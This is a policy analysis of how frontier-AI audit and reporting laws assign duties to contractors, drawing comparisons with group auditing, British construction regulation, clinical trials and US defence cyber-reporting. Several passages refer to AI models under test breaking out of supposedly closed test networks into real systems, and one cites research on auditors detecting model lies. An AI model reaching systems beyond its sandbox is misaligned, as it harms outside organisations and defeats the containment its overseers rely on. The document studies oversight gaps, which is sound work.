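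The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those offices ask for access, they are entitled only to a redacted version. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

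### What "its contractors" means

The audit clause mentions contractors once. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, which are the routine checks a company uses to make people follow its rules. This includes assessing the senior personnel responsible for implementation "by the large frontier developer, its employees, and its contractors".

These controls belong to the developer. The auditor has to ask who at the developer is responsible for making contractors follow the framework, and whether that person has enough authority to do it. The clause does not require an assessment of the contractor's own controls.

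Before the break-ins during Irregular's tests, an auditor could have asked Anthropic who confirmed that each network was closed. The auditor might well have found, without leaving Anthropic's offices, that nobody there had that job.

The auditor probably has no right to enter a contractor's premises or see its records. The act grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work but doesn't specify who must provide them. An auditor could argue that it needs a contractor's records to assess the developer's control over that contractor, so whoever holds those records must hand them over.

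A court would probably reject this. The same clause allows the developer to restrict copying or insist on review at its own premises and gives contractors no such power, which suggests that the materials come from the developer. "Materials" also wouldn't normally describe a building or an interview. The penalties Skadden describes apply only to large frontier developers, so a contractor that refused the auditor access would face no fine under the act.

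In practice, the auditor can see what the developer already holds or can demand under its contracts. If a contract allows inspections, the auditor can ask the developer to arrange one. Otherwise, it can only ask the contractor to agree to one.

| Contractor | What the lead company usually holds | What usually only the contractor holds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | Test instructions and transcripts | Network settings, and results for other customers |
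| Data supplier | The instructions it sent and the examples it received | Who did the work, and who could read the instructions |
| Compute provider | Bills and logs of its own jobs | Records of physical access and of repairs to the machines |

Checking the items in the right-hand column can save an auditor a lot of work. Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, six had reached real systems. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. By comparison, if 1% of the test networks had an open connection, an auditor who checked the settings of 300 networks at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software can search every transcript, which removes the need to sample, but the auditor has to know what to search for.

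### The federal bill

The U.S. House bill would require a similar yearly audit and uses the same phrase about contractors. Its auditor would have access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", so it could interview staff and look at machines. This bill also does not specify who must grant that access. The audit would be narrower than the Illinois one because it would cover only the developer's compliance with its own framework.

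A licensed verification organisation would also judge whether safeguards were adequate at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. It would report at least every six months.

The bill specifies that the developer must grant access. The organisation must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the Commerce Department should learn if a compute provider refused to cooperate. Officials could also see the unredacted report on request. The organisation must also be independent of the AI industry, which should prevent it from owning part of a data supplier.

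If the organisation subcontracted part of an assessment, the subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the organisation for that work and have the same obligations on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. These rules do not apply to the auditors who carry out the yearly compliance audit.

The bill has no matching clause for the developer's own contractors. If a verification organisation hires a small biology laboratory to test whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, the laboratory takes on the organisation's obligations. But the firm that wrote the model's biology training problems has none and need not answer the laboratory's questions, even though it may know a lot about what the developer wanted the model to learn.

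The organisation would remain "fully responsible" for the laboratory's work, but it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It would mainly risk losing its licence. The immunity covers licensed organisations, and a subcontractor may not have a licence, so the laboratory could be more exposed to lawsuits than the organisation that hired it.

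Congress could add a clause requiring contractors that handle an unreleased model to give the developer's auditor the same access that the developer must give. The Commerce Department might achieve much of this without a new clause. The bill tells the official in charge to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and these could include a commitment to obtain inspection rights from contractors. The yearly audit would then check whether the developer had obtained those rights.

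### How accountants audit several companies at once

Financial auditors have long had to deal with work done elsewhere, because a large company's accounts combine those of many subsidiaries. ISA 600, the international standard for auditing groups, makes one lead auditor solely responsible for the opinion on the whole group. The lead auditor can use other firms to examine subsidiaries, but it must direct and review those firms' work, and it normally may not mention the firms in its report.

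American standards also let the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm. The lead auditor can state in its report that the other firm audited a subsidiary, and how much of the group's assets or revenue that subsidiary represents. The other firm is then responsible for that part.

Suppose a training run involves a lead company, a data supplier and a compute provider. Under the international approach, the lead company's auditor would decide what needed checking at the other two, supervise anyone who helped, and sign a single report. A regulator would have one auditor to question. But the auditor would need access to all three companies, and it would be responsible for the checks at the other two, which it would know much less well than the lead company.

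Under the American option, separate auditors could examine the data supplier's vetting of staff and the compute provider's security, and the lead auditor would refer to their reports. This makes it easier to keep each company's secrets separate, but the auditors can miss a fault that comes from a mismatch between two companies' work. In Irregular's tests, one auditor might have confirmed that Anthropic's prompts were clear, and another that Irregular had built the networks as it understood the request, without either comparing the prompts with the networks.

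A training run also lacks a good measure of each company's share, whereas accountants can use money. If shares were measured in FLOP, the compute provider would get credit for the entire run and a supplier of handwritten examples would get none. Cost is a more sensible measure, but using it could disqualify the lead company's auditor from leading the audit. Under the American rules for listed companies, a firm ordinarily cannot be the lead auditor if the other auditors it refers to in its report cover more than half of the group's assets or revenue. A similar rule based on cost would disqualify the lead company's auditor if $600 million of a $1 billion run went to a compute provider audited by another firm.

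The more basic difficulty is that an independent contractor is not part of the lead company's group. A parent company can order its subsidiary to open its books, but the lead company cannot order an independent cloud company to do so.

Accountants use another method for outside services such as payroll. The payroll company hires its own auditor, who tests its controls over a period and writes a report that its customers' auditors can use. This method fits a firm like Irregular better than a group audit does. If five developers used the same 20 contractors, sharing one report per contractor would reduce the number of inspections from 100 to 20.

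Developers already obtain some certificates of this kind for themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions SOC 2, a common type of report on a company's security controls. Such a report helps only if it covers the right controls. A report on how a testing firm managed its passwords, for example, would not have revealed an open test network. These reports can also leave out the contractor's own suppliers, which the customer's auditor then has to examine some other way.

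### How far an audit of a whole company goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a developer as a whole. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while a riskier version runs inside the company, or find that a product is secure without noticing that the model weights are poorly guarded. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argued for regulating companies rather than training runs, are among the paper's many co-authors.

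Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers, but their argument also applies to suppliers. They note that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and the components may come from different companies. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if that model has been audited. By the same reasoning, an audit of a developer depends partly on the work of its data suppliers and testers, which may not have been audited.

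They propose four levels of assurance, with rough costs and lists of what an auditor should see. The last column below applies those lists to contractors.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it could show about contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Mostly what the developer states |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Samples of training data and logs, and interviews with the developer's staff |
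| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All the training data, and detailed records of computing |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Facilities inspected at short notice, and hardware tested for tampering |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think the two higher levels were technically feasible yet. At the levels they recommend, an auditor would therefore see a contractor's work mainly through the developer's records. Even an audit at the high level could miss tampering in the hardware supply chain.

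One proposal, which cites auditing standards on missing evidence, is that the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. Under those standards, an accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An AI auditor could similarly report that it could not confirm a data centre's security. That seems fair to a developer that never asked for inspection rights, but less fair to one that asked every cloud company with enough chips and was refused by all of them.

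An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access by examining more data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on AI models by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much data it had and how much of a model's internal workings it could see.

In one task, auditors had to detect lies by four large language models and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 replies and no view inside the model averaged 0.90, and one with 100 replies and a view of a single internal layer averaged 0.92. An auditor with both the 3,000 replies and the internal layer scored 0.98. But even the best-equipped auditors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on.

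More data did not help in part of another task, where the auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The models were small classifiers that gave yes-or-no answers, and an auditor that saw only those answers did no better than guessing, however many it saw.

These experiments were about models, and a contractor's paperwork is a different kind of evidence, but the second task is fairly close to an auditor's situation. An auditor who receives only a contractor's own summaries may not be able to detect a false one, even with more summaries. The auditor needs some of the underlying records, such as the network settings.

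Outside reviewers sometimes get little access even to the developer. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. OpenAI had run the test itself. If a contractor had run it, the researchers would have needed the contractor's cooperation too.

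### Security and trade secrets

A contractor has good reason to be wary of a customer's auditor. Irregular's files cover work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so an auditor examining its tests for Anthropic could easily come across the other two companies' unreleased models. Data suppliers have a similar problem because their customers' instructions can reveal training methods.

Companies considering a merger already face this difficulty. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing their "clean teams", people who are allowed to see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. A contractor's own auditor could do much the same by examining all its customers' tests and telling each customer only about its own.

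Another worry is theft, because each person who can read sensitive records is another target for attackers. Reviewing records at the contractor's office, without taking copies, reduces this risk but slows the audit. Gomez and colleagues find that internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board, expose less information than an outside firm, but that people may doubt their independence. A developer could send its internal auditors to inspect a contractor and have the external auditor check their work. That would be a reasonable compromise for the most sensitive sites if the external auditor could repeat some of the checks.

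Contractors may also fear how audit findings will be used. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in a lawsuit. A bad finding could hurt a contractor more than a developer, since all the contractor's customers might read about it.

The Illinois act makes this worse, probably by accident, because it lets a developer redact a published report to protect its own trade secrets and cybersecurity but doesn't mention the contractor's. The developer could sometimes justify redacting the contractor's information on grounds of public safety or under other confidentiality laws, but a contractor would be unwise to count on that. The federal bill is better, at least for verification organisations' reports, because it allows redactions to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity without specifying whose. Illinois could adopt the same wording before the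 first audits begin in 2028, which would give contractors one less reason to refuse.

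## How construction, clinical trials and defence contracts settle the same question

Illinois will begin its frontier AI audits in 2028 with almost no experience to draw on. Other industries have divided legal duties between a lead party and its contractors for decades, and researchers and regulators have gathered some figures on how well firms carry out those duties.

### Building sites

In construction, the duties start with the client, the person or organisation the work is for. The EU's *Council Directive 92/57/EEC* (EUR-Lex, 1992) requires the client, or a supervisor acting for it, to appoint a safety coordinator for any site with more than one contractor. The client or supervisor must also notify the authorities before work starts if the work is scheduled to take more than 500 person-days, or to last more than 30 working days with more than 20 people working at once. Appointing a coordinator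 does not relieve the client of its responsibility.

Britain has kept the same thresholds since leaving the EU, in *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (2015). A client must notify if the job will exceed 500 person-days, so twelve people working for 42 days (504 person-days) would require notice, but twenty people working for 25 days (exactly 500) would not. Because the test uses the planned size of the job, the client can apply it before work starts. The notice names the client and its coordinators and gives the expected number of contractors. Unlike the disclosure statements in Illinois and New York, it also lists the contractors already appointed.

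Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* that so much responsibility falls on a commercial client because the client has contractual control, appoints the designers and contractors, and decides how much money and time the project gets. A lead company has the same powers over a training run.

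If more than one contractor is likely to work on the project, the client must appoint two coordinators in writing. The principal designer coordinates safety during planning, and the principal contractor coordinates it during the work. A client that fails to appoint either one must carry out that role's duties itself. Householders are an exception, since few of them know the rules. If a householder appoints nobody, the contractor in control of the work automatically becomes the principal contractor.

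Several of the smaller rules would suit a training run:

- A contractor must not start until it is satisfied that the client knows its legal duties. A cloud company could ask the same of a new customer renting 30,000 chips.
- Anyone working under another's control must report to that person whatever they know about the project that is likely to endanger somebody.
- If a designer abroad prepares the plans, whoever commissioned them in Britain must make sure that the designer's duties are met. If the commissioner is abroad too, the client must do it.
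- Several clients can agree in writing that one of them will act as the client, but the others must still cooperate and share what they know.

The principal contractor's duties last until construction ends. The principal designer keeps a file of safety information that later builders will need, and hands it to the client at the end. A client that sells the building must give the file to the buyer. Under a rule like this, each of Newco's three founders would have received a safety file with its copy of the model.

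### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a refurbishment finished the year before. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the architect (Studio E), the principal contractor (Rydon) and the cladding subcontractor (Harley) each assumed that someone else was responsible for matters affecting fire safety, including the safety of the materials chosen for the outside walls. The fire engineers, Exova, never produced a final fire safety strategy for the refurbished building, and the client did not make sure that they did.

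The refurbishment had a principal contractor, Rydon, so requiring someone to hold that title would not have been enough. Rydon's legal duties as coordinator mostly concerned safety during the works. No firm had an equivalent duty to coordinate everyone's compliance with the building regulations, which govern whether the finished walls are safe in a fire.

England created that duty in October 2023, before the Inquiry finished. *The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* require the client to appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor for compliance with the building regulations. The client can give these roles to the firms that already coordinate safety. If either firm leaves, the client must replace it and carry out its duties until it does.

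The most useful addition for AI is a duty to look beyond one's own work. A contractor that does only part of the building work must consider other work that directly relates to its part, and report any concerns to the principal contractor. Designers have a matching duty and report to the principal designer. Under a rule like this, Irregular would have had to compare the networks it built with the prompts that Anthropic wrote for them.

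The regulations also cover what happens when a coordinator is replaced during a project. The departing coordinator has 28 days to give the client a document explaining the arrangements it made, and its replacement must review those arrangements. For most building work, the client must tell the authorities about a new coordinator within 14 days. Taller residential blocks and other "higher-risk" buildings have a separate procedure. At the end of the project, each coordinator signs a statement that it fulfilled its duties.

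Reform since the Inquiry's report has been slower. The government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) counts 30 of 61 recommendations as complete, but only 9 of the 28 that concern the construction industry. Ministers have agreed to create the single construction regulator the Inquiry wanted, but Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation* reports that it will not start work before 2028. A licensing system for principal contractors on higher-risk buildings is still in development, according to Edwin Coe's *The Government’s Annual Report 2026*, and the government is considering whether senior managers should personally sign for a building's compliance.

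### How well the construction rules work

According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, HSE paid for a study of the principal designer's role that drew on 849 survey responses and 20 organisations. HSE's *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* summarises the results. Principal designers carried out 13 of 20 typical activities on average, and their compliance with the regulations was "variable". Of the respondents, 51% thought the role could bring high value to future projects.

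The 20 activities were only indicative and some projects may not have needed them all, so the average of 13 does not mean that principal designers were 65% compliant. The figures also come from what people said about their own industry, and people who answer a survey about safety duties may take those duties more seriously than people who don't.

HSE has since reviewed the regulations a second time and concluded that they remain "fit for purpose", according to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*. But Gooding's *CDM a decade on* describes familiar problems in the same review. Clients often appoint the principal designer just before construction begins, after the important design decisions have been made. Many clients still believe they can delegate all their safety duties, which the law does not allow. Firms produce thick files of copied material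 that help nobody on site. Since the 2023 rules, the industry has also had two different roles called "principal designer", and people confuse them.

A default rule has little effect when a client does not know about it. An AI law could reduce this problem by requiring the lead company to confirm, in a notice before the training run, that it has appointed a coordinator or taken on the role itself.

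Accident figures are harder to interpret. HSE counted 51 construction workers killed in the year to March 2024 and 35 the following year, though the same design and management regulations were in force throughout. Chance alone can easily change a count that size by ten or so from one year to the next. Evans notes in *CDM 2015 review* that the industry's fatal injury rate has stayed well above the average for all industries. That does not show that the regulations failed, because building work would be more dangerous than office work under any rules.

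Non-fatal injuries are more common, which should make a trend easier to see, but they are reported less reliably. Construction Management's *HSE launches consultation on RIDDOR changes* describes both underreporting and overreporting to the official accident scheme. According to HSE, an evaluation of the previous (2007) regulations found that site and design practices had improved between 2006 and 2010. However, a recession hit the industry in the middle of that period, and the 2007 regulations took effect at every large site in Britain at the same time, so there was no comparable group of sites without them.

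### Drug trials in America and Europe

The responsible party in an American drug trial is the sponsor, which federal rules define as a person who "takes responsibility for and initiates" the trial. This is close to California's definition of a frontier developer, and here too the responsible party doesn't have to do the work itself. Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation, a company that recruits hospitals, monitors them and handles the data.

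The American sponsor can transfer any or all of its legal obligations to that company, but only in writing. If it transfers only some of them, the document must describe each one, and the sponsor keeps any obligation the document leaves out. The contractor answers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the obligations it takes on, and if it fails to meet them, it faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would. The sponsor's application to the FDA must name the contractor and list the transferred obligations, so the FDA knows who is responsible for each one.

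Under this rule, Irregular would have answered to the regulator for the open networks only if its written agreement with Anthropic had given it the duty to confirm that each network was closed. Otherwise, Anthropic would have kept that duty. Listing the duties in writing might also have exposed the two companies' misunderstanding about internet access before the first test.

A weakness of the American approach is that a sponsor can transfer its duties to a contractor with far less money. A frontier lab could similarly assign its riskiest duties to a small testing firm that has little to lose from a fine. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 avoids this. The sponsor can delegate any of its tasks by written contract but stays responsible, in particular for the safety of participants and the reliability of the data.

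The EU also lets several sponsors of one trial divide their responsibilities by contract. Any responsibility the contract doesn't assign belongs to all of them. They must also choose one sponsor to handle the application for approval, one to answer questions from participants and governments, and one to carry out any corrective measures the authorities order. A similar rule would help the three equal partners in the earlier example, who might otherwise file three reports or none, by making them choose one partner to report.

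EU clinical trial rules set a deadline for each step in reporting. A doctor running a trial normally has 24 hours to tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event. If the event is an unexpected fatal reaction to the drug, the sponsor must report it to the authorities within seven days of learning about it. If a doctor learned of such a death on 1 March, the authorities would therefore hear of it by about 9 March, wherever the sponsor is based. None of the frontier AI laws sets a deadline for the first step, when a contractor would tell the developer about an incident.

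The sponsor's duties begin before the first patient takes the drug. In the United States, the sponsor must usually wait 30 days after submitting its application before starting the trial, so that the FDA can object. It must generally keep its records until two years after the drug's approval or the end of testing. In the EU, the main trial records must be kept for at least 25 years after the trial ends, and any new owner of the records takes over that duty.

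Clear rules have not always made companies act. In the early 2000s the drug company Aventis ran a trial of its antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients, and hired the contract research organisation PPD to help monitor it. A doctor who had enrolled some 400 of the patients falsified records and later went to prison. In 2007 the FDA sent Aventis's successor company a warning letter about poor monitoring of the trial. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had worked for PPD, told Congress in 2008 that she had seen signs of fraud and that both companies had known about them. Aventis denied having suspected fraud. If Cisneros's account is right, a duty on PPD to tell only Aventis would have changed little, because Aventis already knew of the signs.

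DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% of 4,209 clinical trials had posted their results to the American registry within the one-year legal deadline, and 64% had posted them at all. These figures measure openness about results and are weak evidence about patient safety. They also don't compare trials that transferred duties to a contractor with trials that did not.

In 2007, the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over six years. With so few inspections, the number of violations found depends heavily on which sites inspectors choose, and they tend to choose those that matter most to a drug's approval.

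Reports can also be too numerous to help. Jarow and colleagues examined 160 urgent safety reports that the FDA's cancer office received in 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. Sponsors had reported many events that the drug probably hadn't caused. An AI regulator that asked for a report on every near miss could also receive mostly uninformative reports, which is another reason to ask for one report per fault.

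### Defence contractors report for themselves

The US Defense Department puts a standard clause in contracts that involve sensitive but unclassified military information. The clause requires a contractor to report to the department within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident that affects this information or the systems that hold it. Incidents include events with only a "potentially adverse" effect, so the contractor doesn't have to confirm a theft before reporting.

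The contractor must include the same clause in any subcontract that involves handling this kind of information, and subcontractors must do the same with their own suppliers. Each firm reports directly to the government, and its 72 hours start when that firm discovers the incident. A subcontractor must then give the company above it the report number the government assigned, but the clause does not require it to share the report.

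This solves much of the confidentiality problem that a shared testing firm would have. Irregular could have sent the government a full account of a fault that affected three competitors, and given each customer a reference number without revealing anything about the other two. On the department's form, a firm also lists the contracts an incident may have affected, so an official can see from one report that several customers share a problem.

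If a similar clause had applied to the open networks, Anthropic's report would have been due by 27 July, because it had identified its first three cases by 24 July 2026. Irregular, which learned of the fault from Anthropic on 27 July, would have had until 30 July. An official could then have known, five days before OpenAI disclosed its case, that one testing firm had a fault on its networks. The clause as written would not have covered these events, because it protects military information and the break-ins harmed other organisations.

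A firm must protect the information from the time it receives it, and its duty to report begins each time it discovers an incident. After reporting, the firm must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can request them. If the department asks, the firm must also give it access to further information or equipment for a forensic examination, which is much more than the Illinois auditor can demand from a contractor. Under the department's rules, a report is not by itself evidence of poor security, which should make firms somewhat more willing to report early.

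If a company forgets to pass the clause down, its subcontractor probably has no duty to report. The company has broken its own contract, but the government may not find out until something goes wrong. The British client's default duties are safer in this respect, because they apply even if no one writes them into a contract.

The available figures concern security more than reporting. A 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found that 87% scored below 70 on the department's security scale, where full compliance is 110. CyberSheath benefits from bad results, but contractors have a reason to overstate their scores. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant put its score at -142. The firm had also used another company to host its email without making sure that company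 met the security rules. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims.

The share of incidents that contractors report is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed or concealed. A rise in reports could mean more attacks or more honest reporting. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification programme that includes outside assessments for many contractors, which should at least make the security scores more reliable.

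### What happens to a duty that nobody has assigned

| System | Who has the main duties | When they begin and end | If nobody takes a duty on |
|---|---|---|---|
| British construction | The client and the coordinators it appoints | From planning until the work is finished, after which the safety file stays with the owner | The client carries out the coordinators' duties |
| American drug trials | The sponsor, or a contractor for obligations it has accepted in writing | From before the first patient until about two years after approval or the end of testing | The sponsor keeps it |
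| EU drug trials | The sponsor or co-sponsors | From the application until at least 25 years after the trial, for records | All the co-sponsors have it |
| US defence contracts | Each firm that handles covered information | From receipt of the information, with reports due 72 hours after each discovery | A subcontractor without the clause probably has no duty |

In construction and clinical trials, an unassigned duty reverts by default to whoever set up the project. That party could have prevented the gap by assigning the duty, so the default gives it a reason to do so in good time. A frontier AI law could apply the same rule to whoever initiated the run, or to all the initiators if there were several.

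A default rule about who holds a duty helps less when the law doesn't create that duty. The state frontier laws don't require anyone to check a test network or compare one contractor's work with another's, so Anthropic had no such duty to keep or pass to Irregular. England's rule-makers had to create the duty to coordinate building compliance before a default could assign it to anyone.

### Where the comparison with AI training breaks down

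A building site is in one enclosed place, so the principal contractor can keep strangers out and post the notice in the site office, and an inspector can see most of the work in an afternoon. A training run has a data centre, but the people who grade the model's answers may be in a dozen countries, and the test networks may belong to a firm in Tel Aviv. Drug trials are a closer match, because one trial can involve a hundred hospitals. All of them must follow the same protocol, which regulators have seen in advance. A lead company could write a similar document for its testers, though it would want to keep most of its training plans from its data suppliers.

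Construction law and clinical-trial law both organise duties around a single project. If a scaffolding firm finds a defective clamp on one site, the design and management regulations don't require it to warn its clients elsewhere. Irregular's fault crossed from one customer to another in this way. The defence clause handles such a fault better because each firm reports on its own systems, whichever customers they serve. But the Defense Department can impose the clause because it pays for the work. No government pays for most frontier training runs, so a legislature would have to create the duty.

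The older industries also have more settled standards. Defence contractors work from a list of 110 security requirements, and trial sponsors follow an international guideline on good clinical practice. A large frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. This doesn't excuse every gap, since checking whether a test network can reach the internet is about as easy as checking whether a trench will hold. On a British site, a competent person must inspect a trench with supports at the start of each shift, and nobody may work in it until any fault has been fixed.

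Licensing is a smaller difference between AI and these industries than it seems. AI testers have no professional licence to lose, unlike the doctor in charge of patients at a trial site, but construction has few licences too. Inside Housing's *Government presses on with plans for single construction regulator* quotes officials who describe most building professions as self-regulated or unregulated. Britain's principal contractors do not yet need a licence, while the organisations that verify AI developers' safeguards would need one if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

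Reporting rules can largely accommodate the speed of AI training. The FDA's 30-day wait is nearly a third of a 96-day training run, and idle chips are expensive, but a lead company could file while it was still preparing its data. The British building notice involves no waiting period. Deadlines of 24 or 72 hours would work as well for AI as they do elsewhere.

The slow pace of legislation is harder to fix. If England's single construction regulator opens in 2028, it will do so eleven years after the Grenfell fire. Building methods have changed only moderately in that time, but California's computing threshold began to look out of date less than a year after the law took effect, when Jared Kaplan published the figures for Anthropic's 2026 models.
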